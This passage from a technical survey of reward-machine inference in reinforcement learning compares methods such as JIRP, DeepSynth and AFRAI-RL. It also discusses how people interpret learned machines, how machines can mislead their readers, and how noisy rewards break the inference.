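| Office: b, c, a, then the same again | 2 million | 1.8 million | not reached | not reached |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million | not reached |
| Minecraft: hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached | not reached |
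| Minecraft: spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached | not reached |

Xu, Wu and colleagues report that AFRAI-RL converges "88.8% faster" than any baseline in the worst case. A baseline converged only on the third task, where AFRAI-RL took 4.0 million steps and the baseline took 4.5 million. The first figure is 88.9% of the second, so AFRAI-RL saved about 11% of the steps.

AFRAI-RL has a clearer lead on the other four tasks, but the training limits make it hard to say how large that lead is. JIRP needed 4.5 million steps on the third task, and training on each of the other tasks lasted at most 2 million. JIRP might have solved some of them with more training. It also isn't clear how many steps the membership queries took. An episode in the first office task has 200 steps, so a query that runs to the limit of 500 episodes takes 100,000 steps. If the reported totals include these steps, at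 most two queries can have run to the limit before AFRAI-RL found an optimal policy.

LRM probably failed because its objective, predicting the next label, does not suit these tasks. In the corridor, after an empty label, the agent can reach the coffee machine, reach the office or get another empty label, whether or not it has had coffee. A machine that remembers the coffee therefore predicts the next label no better than a one-state machine, so LRM's objective does not favor it. Adding "reward received" to the events would change this, because the label at the office would then depend on whether the agent had had coffee. JIRP has the opposite weakness in the cookie task, where it could settle on the one-state machine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well LRM works in the partially observable tasks it was designed for.

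### Learning a machine before any reward

JIRP has to wait until the agent earns a reward by chance. In the corridor this takes a few random steps, but in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, it may never happen. To get the first reward, the agent must climb down a ladder, jump onto a rope, climb down a second ladder and jump over a skull to reach a key. The key is worth 100 points, and opening a door with it is worth another 300. DQN, a neural version of Q-learning, scored no points in this game.

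In *DeepSynth*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019) make this objection to JIRP and propose inferring the automaton from the order in which the agent encounters objects, whether or not it has received any reward. They assume that an existing image segmentation program can pick out candidate objects on the screen, such as the ladders, the rope, the key and the doors. The program does not have to identify the objects, because their names can be arbitrary as long as they are distinct.

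Like JIRP with a SAT solver, DeepSynth starts its search with one state and adds another whenever the search fails. But without rewards, there are no examples of what the automaton should reject, so a one-state automaton that accepts everything fits any trace. DeepSynth therefore rules out any automaton that allows a sequence of l objects that does not occur in the trace. If l is 2, for example, and the agent has never gone from the first ladder straight to the key, the automaton must not allow that step. A larger l makes the automaton follow the trace more closely and generalise less.

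Atari traces are long, so DeepSynth cuts them into overlapping windows of fixed length and keeps one copy of each distinct window. It then checks the resulting automaton against the whole trace and adds missing pieces until the trace fits. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that running time grew linearly with trace length with windows and exponentially without them.

A deep reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy that depends on both the game state and the automaton state. The agent has an incentive to explore as many objects as possible, and this exploration produces new traces and extends the automaton. The agent can therefore reach the ladder, then the rope, then the key without a reward at each stage.

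Hasanbeig and colleagues claim that DeepSynth reduced the number of training iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with the approaches available at the time. This figure summarises a set of experiments that includes Montezuma's Revenge, rather than that game alone. The automaton depends on the segmentation program finding the objects that matter. It describes the order in which the agent encountered things, so it can contain steps unrelated to the reward.

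*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers a reward machine without observing the rewards or the machine's states, but it needs an optimal policy to learn from.

The table compares JIRP with the four main alternatives.

| Method | Evidence | Machine it looks for | What makes it revise the machine | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP | Labels and rewards of episodes it predicted wrongly | Fewest states that reproduce the rewards | An unexpected reward | Optimal policy in the limit, if machines are minimal and episodes long enough |
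| LRM | Labels, with rewards used only to fill in the outputs | Best predictor of the next label, up to a fixed number of states | An unexpected label | With unlimited data, a perfect machine gets the best possible score, but so may others |
| ISA | Events, and whether the task has succeeded, failed or is still open | Fewest states, then fewest rules | A trace that ends in the wrong kind of state | Fewest states for a given limit on edges |
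| AFRAI-RL | Labels and rewards, including those of sequences the agent tries on purpose | Smallest automaton that agrees with the answers | An unexpected reward or a corrected answer | Optimal policy in the limit, with the same bound on episode length as JIRP |
| DeepSynth | Order in which the agent encounters objects, even without reward | Fewest states that fit the trace without allowing unseen short sequences | New traces from exploration | Smallest automaton for the chosen settings, which need not describe the reward |

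## What a person can read off a learned reward machine

A trained policy is a large table or a neural network, and the agent can only query its reward function. A learned reward machine is usually a small graph with event names on its edges. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues argue in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of DeepSynth, that such a graph lets a human observer interpret the agent's solution at a high level. How well it does so depends on what a reader can infer from its states, edges, paths and sinks.

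### States, edges, paths and sinks

Each machine state groups the histories that the machine treats alike, so the states show which facts about the past can still affect the reward. The machine that Xu and colleagues wrote by hand for their driving task has four states: priority road (v₀), ordinary road (v₁), stopped on an ordinary road (v₂) and rule broken (v₃). A reader can tell from these states that the car's route and how many intersections it has passed do not affect later rewards.

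Learned states have no names, so the reader has to name them from their edges. In the coffee machine, only coffee leads into v₁ and only the office leads out of it, so "has coffee" is a fair name. In the run worked by hand, one hypothesis machine had a state that the agent could enter by waiting. The best name for it would be "has done something other than go to the office", and such an odd name is a hint that the machine is wrong.

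Names also make individual mistakes easier to spot. In their prose description of the driving machine, Xu and colleagues write that a car returns to v₀ if it stops and then drives straight on. They must have meant v₁, because the car is still on an ordinary road. If the edge did lead to v₀, the machine would send a law-abiding car to v₃ as soon as it stopped at the next intersection.

An edge gives the exact condition that ends a stage. In the office task with decorations, Toro Icarte and colleagues label the last edge "office and not decoration", with a reward of 1. An edge can also resolve an ambiguity in a written description. Xu and colleagues add to their Minecraft plank task that the agent cannot use the toolshed before it has wood, which could mean that an early visit has no effect or that it ruins the attempt. A reward machine must have a transition for "toolshed" in its initial state.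 If that transition leads back to the initial state, the early visit has no effect, and if it leads to a sink that gives no reward, the attempt is over.

The paths through a reward machine show the order of the task's stages. In one task from *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to visit both yellow checkpoints on a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints and then go to a goal cell. An ordinary reward machine for this task splits into two branches, one for each order of the yellow checkpoints, and the branches meet again before the goal. If the agent must repeat something a fixed number of times, the same event appears on several edges of a chain, as "office" does in the task "office, coffee, office, mail". A loop means that the agent can repeat the stage indefinitely, as in the machine that rewards one delivery for each coffee.

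Branches soon make a graph hard to read. The machine for two yellow checkpoints has five states, not counting a rejecting state, and the machine for four has 17, because it has to distinguish every subset of checkpoints the agent may have visited. The machines that Ardon and colleagues learn can have "all yellow checkpoints" on a single edge, so they need three states however many checkpoints there are.

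No reward can follow once the machine enters a sink state whose output is always 0, such as v₃ in the driving machine. In another task from Ardon and colleagues, the agent must visit any green checkpoint except number 12 and then reach the goal without stepping on lava. The learned machine enters a rejecting state if the agent steps on lava.

A minimal reward machine doesn't separate failure from success in this way. In the task with decorations, a person would probably draw one state for "delivered the coffee" and another for "broke a decoration". Both output 0 forever, so they are equivalent, and JIRP with a SAT solver would return a machine with one state for both. The reader can tell the two outcomes apart only by the edges into that state, which give 1 for a delivery and 0 for a breakage. Subgoal automata have separate states for the two outcomes. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal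 Automata for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts them with reward machines that have no explicit goal or dead end because they can also represent continuing tasks.

### A learned automaton, edge by edge

Hasanbeig and colleagues print the automaton that DeepSynth learned for the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. It is not strictly a reward machine, because it does not output rewards, but a person reads it in the same way. It has seven states, and these edges lead from the start to the door:

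| Edge | Label | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ to q₂ | middle ladder | The agent climbs down from its starting place |
| q₁ to q₃ | rope | The agent jumps to the rope without using the ladder |
| q₂ to q₃ | rope | The agent gets from the ladder to the rope |
| q₃ to q₄ | right ladder | The agent reaches the second ladder |
| q₄ to q₅ | left ladder | The agent crosses to the third ladder |
| q₅ to q₆ | key | The agent takes the key, for 100 points |
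| q₆ to q₇ | door | The agent opens a door, for 300 points |

The automaton stays in the same state while the agent touches nothing or remains on the same object. Three more edges have ladder labels, presumably for an agent that turns back.

The graph shows that five stages separate the start from the first reward if the agent uses every ladder. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, most deep reinforcement learning methods get as far as q₄ through random exploration, so the difficult part of the level begins there. The graph also shows that the middle ladder is optional, since two routes lead to q₃. Hasanbeig and colleagues say this shortcut is not obvious even to a human player.

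The labels limit what a reader can learn from the graph. The agent dies if it touches the skull on its way to the key, but the skull does not appear in the automaton because Hasanbeig and colleagues left it out of the events. They also chose the names, and a reader who saw "obj3" instead of "rope" would have to check the screen to find out what it was.

The inference settings also matter. Hasanbeig and colleagues used l = 2, so any two successive labels on a path also appeared in succession in the recorded play. A longer path may combine pieces from different attempts. A missing edge shows only that the agent did not take that step in the recorded play, not that the game forbids it.

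### Following an episode by its machine state

While the agent acts, the machine is always in one state, and Parac and colleagues describe each state as encoding the agent's progress toward the goal. A log of machine states therefore divides an episode into stages.

Take the task "office, coffee, office, mail", and suppose that the machine has one state for each stage and ignores places visited out of turn. An agent that happens to pass the coffee machine first would leave this log:

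| Place visited | Reward | Machine state afterwards | Next place needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | w₀ | office |
| Coffee machine | 0 | w₀ | office |
| Office | 0 | w₁ | coffee machine |
| Coffee machine | 0 | w₂ | office |
| Office | 0 | w₃ | mail |
| Mail | 1 | w₄ | none |

The reward machine's state does not change on the first visit to the coffee machine, so the visit does not count. The rewards alone are four zeros and a 1, so nobody could tell from them which earlier visits were necessary.

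The log is even more useful when the agent fails. An agent that never finds the office and an agent that does everything except collect the mail both earn a return of 0, but the first ends the episode in w₀ and the second in w₃. A developer could find the stage at which training is stuck by counting how many episodes end in each state.

JIRP picks each action from the q-function of the current machine state. If many episodes end in w₂, a developer can open the q-function for w₂ and draw the preferred move in each cell as an arrow on the floor plan. The arrows should lead to the office. This works because the q-function is a small table. DeepSynth instead has a separate neural network for each automaton state, with screen images as input. A reader can tell from the automaton state which network is in use, but not why that network prefers one move to another.

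A developer also can't tell everything the agent is pursuing from the current stage alone. DeepSynth gives the agent a small bonus whenever it enters an automaton state for the first time in an episode, so the agent may head for a place only because it has not been there yet. While JIRP is still learning, the log depends on a hypothesis machine that may be wrong. Each inference produces new states, so a developer can compare old and new logs only where the states are equivalent.

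A recurrent neural network can also remember earlier events, but its memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them. To find out whether the numbers record a visit to the office, a researcher would have to collect them from many episodes and look for a pattern. Hasanbeig and colleagues remark that observations such as the shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge are difficult to extract from LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. (This is a comment on their drawing, not the result of an experiment.)

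The recurrent network has the advantage of needing no labels. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the machine state can replace the whole history if the agent can query the true labelling function. Without that access, neither the agent nor a person reading the log can be sure which state the machine is in.

### Comparing and checking machines

Because the machine is finite, a program can answer some questions about it by searching it exhaustively, without a person studying the graph.

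A developer who has already written down the intended machine may still find it useful to compare it with a learned one, because the learner infers its machine from rewards the environment actually gave. A difference between the two points to a fault in the reward code, the labelling function or the inference.

The program tracks the agent's cell together with the states of both machines. From each new combination, it tries every possible move and compares the two outputs. It checks shorter episodes first, so the first difference it finds gives a shortest episode on which the machines differ. If it runs out of new combinations without finding a difference, the machines give the same outputs on every episode that can occur.

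The other kind of search checks a property, such as "no reward without coffee", and doesn't require an intended machine. For this property, the program adds a monitor, a two-state machine that starts in "no coffee yet" and moves to "coffee seen" at the first label that contains coffee. The learned machine violates the property if it ever outputs a positive reward while the monitor remains in "no coffee yet".

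In the three-cell corridor, the hypothesis machine "the office pays" has a single state. The agent starts in the middle cell, and the program tries its three moves:

- Waiting gives the empty label and an output of 0, and nothing changes.
- Going left gives "c" and an output of 0, and the monitor moves to "coffee seen".
- Going right gives "o" and an output of 1 while the monitor is still in "no coffee yet".

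The third move violates the property, so the program returns the one-step episode "o". The true machine outputs 0 for this episode, so the comparison with the intended machine also finds it. The property check finds no violation when run on the true machine, where it visits seven combinations of cell, machine state and monitor state.

The table gives the results for all five wrong machines from the run worked by hand. It also includes the machine that still fitted every trace at the end of that run, in which an early visit to the office forfeits the reward.

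| Hypothesis machine | Shortest episode on which it differs from the true machine | No reward without coffee? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pays | c, -, o | holds |
| The office pays | o | violated by o |
| The office pays once the agent has done anything else | -, o | violated by -, o |
| The office pays at every step once the agent has had coffee | c, -, o, o | holds |
| The office pays once for each coffee | c, -, o, -, c, -, o | holds |
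| An early visit to the office forfeits the reward | o, -, c, -, o | holds |

The comparison helps most in the last row, because a trained agent would rarely produce this five-step episode, whereas the program finds it immediately. The developer could then make the agent carry out the episode and add the trace to the sample.

The property check is weaker, since four wrong machines pass it, including the one that never gives a reward. A result of "holds" is true of the machine, but it applies to the task only as far as the machine's rewards match the task's.

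Both searches must take into account which moves are possible. If the program ignores the environment and tries all label sequences, it finds a shorter difference for the machine that gives one reward for each coffee, namely c, o, c, o. The agent cannot produce this sequence because the middle cell lies between the coffee machine and the office. A search without the environment can therefore report differences that the agent can never encounter. This could happen with the driving machine that JIRP learned, since Xu and colleagues call it equivalent to the handwritten one only on attainable label sequences.

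### Reported uses

That comparison is one of the few published checks of a learned reward machine against an intended one. Xu and colleagues also print the final machine for each of their eight office and Minecraft tasks, so a reader can compare it with the task description. They do not say how they checked their claim about the driving machines, and they do not report finding any fault by reading a machine.

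Ardon and colleagues inspected a learned machine to find out why an agent with ordinary reward machines failed their hardest task, which is to visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow checkpoints and checkpoint 7, and then reach the goal. They found that the machine was incorrect, and attributed the failure to the size of the machine that the method had to find, which has two more states than theirs and twice as many edges. They could not have told from the return alone whether the machine or the policy was at fault.

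They also demonstrated transfer by taking the machine an agent had learned with two yellow checkpoints and reusing it in grids with four and six. They retrained the policy for the stage "visit all yellow checkpoints", starting from the old one, because that stage had changed. They kept the policy for going to the goal. The agent learned both new tasks considerably faster than one that started from scratch. This is good evidence that the machine divides the task into reusable parts, though the tasks differed only in the number of checkpoints. Xu and colleagues also suggest, as future work, copying q-functions between equivalent states of different tasks.

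The shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest case of researchers learning something they had not put into a machine from the machine itself. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* might allow a different kind of inspection, since someone could apply its method to another group's trained agent if the agent's policy was optimal.

Ardon and colleagues call reward machines "expressive and interpretable" when they introduce them, but without testing this, since their experiments measure returns, learning speed and transfer. Hasanbeig and colleagues call their automata human-interpretable and cite the shortcut as evidence, but they found it themselves, in a game they knew. In all of these demonstrations, the people who read the machine had also designed the method and knew the task. Someone new to the task might understand the same graph less well, and only a study with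 such readers could settle this.

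## When the machine misleads its reader

A reward machine can predict every reward correctly and still mislead its reader about the agent or the task. The easiest mistake is to read the machine as a description of what the agent does.

### A correct machine beside a poor policy

The machine describes what earns reward, but the agent chooses actions using its q-functions, which can be poor even when the machine is right. The basic version of JIRP resets all q-functions after every inference, so they are poor when the learner first adopts the correct machine.

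Suppose the last inference in the three-cell corridor returns the true machine. The best route takes three steps, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9², or 0.81. But every q-value is 0 again, so the agent moves at random. If a move into a wall leaves it where it is, it takes 15 steps on average to deliver the coffee, and its expected return is about 0.33. The machine will be the same after training, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agent still moves at random or has learned the best route.

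Long training doesn't always remove the gap between an agent's goal and its behavior. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents, each with its own reward function, to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man for 10 million steps. In videos of the trained agents, the researchers saw occasional actions that looked wrong to a person who knew the agent's goal.

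The machine may not determine the agent's policy, even if that policy is optimal. Suppose a task ends with a reward of 0.2 for delivering mail or 1 for delivering coffee. With γ = 0.9, an optimal agent delivers the coffee if that takes at most 15 steps longer than delivering the mail, and the mail otherwise, because 0.9¹⁶ is less than 0.2. The machine doesn't include the distances or γ, so a reader can't tell from it which one the agent will deliver. If no edge depends on decorations, the reader also can't tell whether the agent will walk around them or break them.

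*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) raises a related doubt about simpler reward functions, which are weighted sums of features. People who understand every feature and its weight may still be unable to work out the best plan.

In 2019, Koul, Greydanus and Fern extracted finite-state machines from trained recurrent policies. These machines output actions instead of rewards, so they describe the agent's behaviour, including its mistakes. If a badly trained agent always waits for a step at the coffee machine, a faithful policy machine includes the wait, but its reader can't tell whether waiting is part of the task or a mistake. A correct reward machine shows that the wait isn't part of the task, because it outputs 0 for the wait and stays in the same state.

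The objection is sound, but it applies to reading the reward machine alone. A developer who also knows how the environment responds to each move can calculate the best possible return, 0.81 in the corridor, and compare it with the agent's average return. An average of 0.33 would show that the policy is poor even though the machine is correct.

### Edges that no episode can test

The driving machine that JIRP learns differs from the handwritten one, but Xu and colleagues say the two are equivalent on all attainable label sequences. The rewards therefore support both machines equally, though a reader may infer different traffic rules from each.

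The labelling function of the driving task allows such differences. The event sp is true when the car stays put at the entrance to an intersection, and pr is true when a step begins at such an entrance and ends on a priority road. A car that waits at an intersection on an ordinary road is still on an ordinary road afterwards, so it produces the label {sp} and never {sp, pr}. Since no episode can produce {sp, pr} in v₁, the state for driving on an ordinary road, an inferred machine may assign any next state and any reward to that label there.

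This is harmless until the environment changes. If a road could gain priority while the car was waiting on it, {sp, pr} would become possible in v₁, and the machine's prediction would depend on an entry that no trace had supported.

In the corridor, 216 machines of the smallest size agree on every possible episode, because no cell has both a coffee machine and the office. The solver could have returned any of them. But their predictions diverge if someone puts a second coffee machine in the office. With the handwritten machine, the agent picks up coffee on its first step into the office and earns the reward by waiting there for one more step. Another of the 216 outputs the reward on the first step. A third enters its final state on that step without giving a reward, so the agent can never earn one.

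There are two partial remedies. A program can list every pair of machine state and label that the agent can reach in the current environment, and a drawing can then leave out the other edges or mark them as guesses. If JIRP is still running when the environment changes, it can also correct the machine after a wrong prediction, but a reader who has only an earlier drawing won't see that anything was wrong.

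Some edges remain untested because the agent never behaves in a way that would test them, even though the environment allows it. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study this problem for models in which the next observation, which can include the reward, depends on the history through a finite automaton. In their simplest example, an agent can wait or run. Waiting shows it "left" or "right" at random. Running shows it whatever it saw first in one model, and "left" or "right" at random in the other.

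If the agent always waits, the two models give the same probability to everything it sees. Someone who initially thought the first model three times as likely as the second should still think it exactly three times as likely after a million steps. Over repeated episodes the agent reaches every state of the first automaton, so visiting all the states isn't enough to tell the models apart. A single run could settle the matter, because seeing left and then right is impossible in the first model and has a probability of 1/4 in the second.

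Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that follows both models at once, using only the actions available to the agent, and looks for a pair of states where one of these actions has different outcome probabilities. If it finds none, no amount of data from this agent can distinguish the models. If the agent can run, the algorithm finds the missing experiment, which is to wait once and then run. Its results matched an exhaustive check of possible histories on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

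If the agent in the corridor always fetches coffee first, we likewise can't tell from its behavior whether visiting the office early forfeits the reward. JIRP's random moves resolve this uncertainty in the limit, but there is no such guarantee for a machine inferred from the logs of a fixed policy.

### Causes of reward that have no event

A reward machine can include only the events that somebody supplied, so anything else, such as the skull in Montezuma's Revenge, is absent from the graph. Leaving out an event can also add states to the machine that correspond to nothing in the task.

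Suppose the designer of the corridor forgot the coffee event. The labels are then "o" for the office and "-" for everything else, including the coffee machine. The agent produces these traces in turn:

| Moves | Trace | Smallest machine that fits all traces so far |
|---|---|---|
| left, right, right | (-, -, o; 0, 0, 1) | 1 state: the office pays |
| right | (o; 0) | 2 states: the office pays after at least one other step |
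| wait, right | (-, o; 0, 0) | 3 states: the office pays after two other steps |
| wait, wait, right | (-, -, o; 0, 0, 0) | none |

The machine in the third row has as many states as the true machine and fits everything the agent has experienced. Its states count steps, so a reader would conclude that the agent must let some time pass before entering the office. The last trace has the same labels as the first but different rewards, so no machine can fit both.

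That contradiction is useful to a developer. If the labels are reliable and the rewards are not random, two such traces prove that the events leave out something that matters. The developer can compare what the agent did in the two episodes and add an event for the difference. (A detector that misreports events can produce the same contradiction, which is a separate problem.)

A missing event is harder to notice when another event always occurs with it. Suppose a lamp hangs over the coffee machine, and the designer supplied an event for the lamp but none for coffee. The reward machine "lamp, then office" predicts every reward in the traces, so a reader would conclude that the lamp matters. The reader could discover the mistake only by moving the lamp.

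Names can mislead even when the right events are present, because they are shorter than the events' definitions. In the driving task, the labelling function makes pr true only for steps that begin at the entrance to an intersection. Xu and colleagues gloss pr as "end in a priority road", which a hurried reader might take to mean that the car is on one. That reader could then wrongly infer from the absence of pr that the car has left the priority road.

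The inference algorithm does not use the names, so swapping "coffee" and "mail" throughout the labels would produce a machine with the same shape and the same rewards. The preprint contains a similar mix-up in its description of the mail task, where the agent fetches the mail and then delivers "the coffee" to the office. This mistake does not affect the machine, because its events record only that the agent has reached certain cells. To find out what an edge means, a reader has to look up the event's definition or replay some of the recorded steps on which the machine took that edge.

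### Inferring the machine from behaviour alone

An observer trying to work out what someone else's agent is pursuing may have no access to its rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask how much of the reward machine such an observer can recover. The observer knows how the environment works, which event belongs to each of its states, and how likely the agent is to take each action, but can't see the rewards or the machine state.

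The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent therefore favours better actions but gives every action some probability, so in time the observer sees the agent act in every situation that can arise.

The observer records these preferences in a prefix tree policy. It gives the probability of each action a for every environment state s and every event sequence σ that could have led there:

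π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(v_I, σ)).

Here δ*(v_I, σ) is the machine state after σ, and π is the agent's policy, which depends on the environment state and the machine state. The observer can estimate the left side from behaviour, but doesn't know the machine used on the right side.

In the corridor, the agent starts in the middle cell and prefers to go left. After the events "-, c, -" it is back in the same cell but now prefers to go right. Since its policy depends only on the cell and the machine state, the two event sequences must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs and use a SAT solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different states. They then fit rewards that make the observed policy optimal.

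Different preferences prove that two machine states differ, but different states can also produce the same preferences. The method can therefore recover the machine only up to policy equivalence, meaning that it can't distinguish between machines whose optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. To recover the machine to this extent, it is enough to know the prefix tree policy for sequences of up to |S| · u² events, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the corridor this is 27, the same as the bound on episode length worked out for JIRP. Both proofs work by cutting out repeated combinations of states.

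Shehab and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In the two patrol tasks, the agent visits four rooms in a fixed order. In the other two, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles to reach certain arrangements in a set order.

| Task | Environment states | Sufficient length by the theorem | Length used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 6, identical except for the numbering of states |
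| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | The true machine, up to numbering |
| Reach block arrangements a, b and c | 60 | 540 | 9 | 2, identical except for numbering |
| Reach a, then b, and avoid d | 60 | 960 | 8 | More than 1,000 |

In the last task, the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches a and then b. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves completely at random, and an observer sees the same behaviour after success and after failure. More than 1,000 machines with four states, as many as the true machine has, fit the observed behaviour, and so does a machine with only three.

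A minimal machine inferred from rewards merges success and failure only if both give the same rewards from then on. Here the observer can't tell the two outcomes apart even though one gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever. The observer also can't determine the absolute size of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward in a task that never ends would not change the agent's preferences.

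The method assumes that the agent is optimal. If a poorly trained agent often waits at the coffee machine, the last step of the method will search for rewards that make the waiting worthwhile, and the reader will mistake the agent's error for part of the task. An agent whose q-functions JIRP has just reset behaves the same after every history, so the smallest machine that fits its behaviour has a single state.

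An optional assumption can also mislead the reader. To reduce the number of pairs, Shehab and colleagues optionally assume that an event leading into a machine state never leads out of it. In the patrol task, this cut the pairs from 168,341 to 7,264, and the method still found the true machine. But the handwritten driving machine violates the assumption, because one stop leads from v₁ to v₂ and a second leads from v₂ to the state for broken rules. No machine inferred under this assumption could express "stop for exactly one time unit".

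*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* also hides the events from the observer, who sees only which cells the agent visits and how likely its actions are after each sequence of cells. The SAT solver must therefore assign a label to every cell while it searches for the machine. In a warehouse task, the agent moves back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The solver found 12 solutions, which differed only in the numbering of the machine states and the labels. For the patrol task it found 36 solutions, which combine six numberings of the machine states with six of the labels.

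These are good results, since each solution groups the cells correctly. But the reader gets "label 2, then label 3" and a map of cells instead of "pickup, then drop-off". Someone still has to decide what the cells have in common and name it, and the data can't confirm that name.

The same paper shows how an observer can choose observations to reduce the ambiguity. With histories of three cells, more than 150,000 solutions fitted the warehouse agent's behaviour. The active method samples some of the remaining candidates and looks for two histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of them and to different states in the rest. It then checks whether the agent behaves differently after these two histories. If it does, that comparison removes about half of the sampled candidates. With samples of 100 candidates, the method had narrowed the set to the 12 correct solutions in all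 15 trials by the time histories were 12 cells long. Randomly chosen comparisons had hardly narrowed it even at 20 cells.

### Whether people read such descriptions correctly

All of this assumes that the reader understands the graph. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shehab and colleagues tested their machines on readers, but researchers have tested related descriptions on readers.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, sets of formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how quantities change over time. The formulas were for an agent in a grid version of capture the flag, and participants had to judge whether they would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is slightly below the 50% expected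 from random guessing if they could answer only yes or no.

Participants also tended to approve specifications, which made them more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is worrying for anyone who hopes to catch errors by reading a reward machine. The corridor machine in which an early visit to the office forfeits the reward looks sensible, so a reader inclined to approve would accept it. Siu and colleagues conclude that their data don't support the belief that formal specifications are inherently interpretable for this purpose. However, a small graph may be easier to read than a set of formulas, so their figure may not apply to reward machines.

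The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues tested whether people can recognise an agent's goal. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation, by choosing one of the four goals. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

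| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image that highlights what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The explanation by expected rewards is the most similar to a reward machine. It worked well only for the goal of losing a life, which 50.5% of answers identified. That was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants needed only to notice the minus sign. They did little better than chance on the other three goals.

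Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When given a description of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were correct. Their ratings of how well they understood each type of explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. So a reader's sense that a reward machine is clear is weak evidence that they have understood it. But participants had to work out the reward from clues about behaviour, whereas a reward machine shows the reward directly, so their low scores don't show that people would misread one.

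Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*. They explained the policy of a simulated self-driving car to 231 people as a decision tree, a program, or one of two versions of a text. All the explanations were consistent with how the car made its decisions. Participants predicted the car's next actions significantly better with the tree than with text, although they rated text as more usable. A drawing of a reward machine resembles a decision tree, since both are graphs with conditions along their paths, so the format itself may help. But the tree described what the car would do, while readers of a reward machine have to work out the agent's actions themselves.

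Sanneman and Shah propose tests that would measure this last step. One is to ask people for the behaviour they think is best and to score it by

1 − (R* − R_H) / R*,

where R* is the return of the best behaviour and R_H the return of the person's suggestion. In the corridor, someone who delivers the coffee but wastes one step on the way would earn 0.9³, or 0.729, instead of 0.81, and so score 0.9. In another test, people choose the best of several trajectories, and in two more they have to say which features matter and how much. Sanneman and Shah designed these tests for weighted sums of features and did not report results, but the first two would work for reward machines without modification. To measure the bias towards approval, an experimenter would also have to include machines with errors in them and ask readers to find the errors.

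## Noisy rewards and unreliable event detection

JIRP requires the rewards its machine predicts to match the observed rewards exactly, and it treats every label as correct. This works in a simulation, where a program computes the rewards and labels. Outside simulation, the reward for a delivery can vary slightly, and a camera can fail to detect a coffee machine. The true machine then contradicts some of the traces. This undermines the argument that JIRP eventually stops changing its machine, because that argument relies on the true machine fitting every trace.

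### How noise breaks the inference

Suppose a delivery in the three-cell corridor adds the trace (c, -, o; 0, 0, 1) to the sample. The next machine reproduces this trace, so it predicts a reward of 1 when the agent takes the same route again. If the reward is 0.98 this time, the trace (c, -, o; 0, 0, 0.98) is a counterexample, so it is also added to the sample.

No machine fits both traces. After "c, -", a deterministic machine is in the same state q in both episodes, and in q it has only one output for "o". In the SAT formula, the two traces require both y(q, o, 1) and y(q, o, 0.98) to be true, which another clause forbids. This happens with any number of states, so the learner keeps trying larger machines forever. RPNI-RM fails earlier, because one edge of its prefix tree would need two rewards.

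If the labels differ slightly, the inference succeeds but gives a worse machine. Suppose the agent waited for a step before the second delivery, and the sample also includes a trip without coffee: (o; 0), (c, -, o; 0, 0, 1) and (-, c, -, o; 0, 0, 0, 0.98). Two states would be enough if both deliveries had earned 1, but the machine now needs three because "o" has three different rewards. In one of the smallest machines that fit, coffee has no effect and the states count empty labels. Reaching the office earns 0 at the start, 1 after one empty label and 0.98 after two.

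Rounding the rewards first doesn't solve the problem. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.98 becomes 1, but 0.94 and 0.96 become 0.9 and 1.0.

Wrong labels cause the same contradiction. If the detector misses the coffee machine, a successful delivery has the same labels as waiting twice and then entering the office, just as if the designer had forgotten the coffee event. Even a low error rate is enough, because a detector that is wrong on 1% of steps labels a 1,000-step episode correctly only about once in 23,000 episodes.

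### Rewards drawn from a distribution

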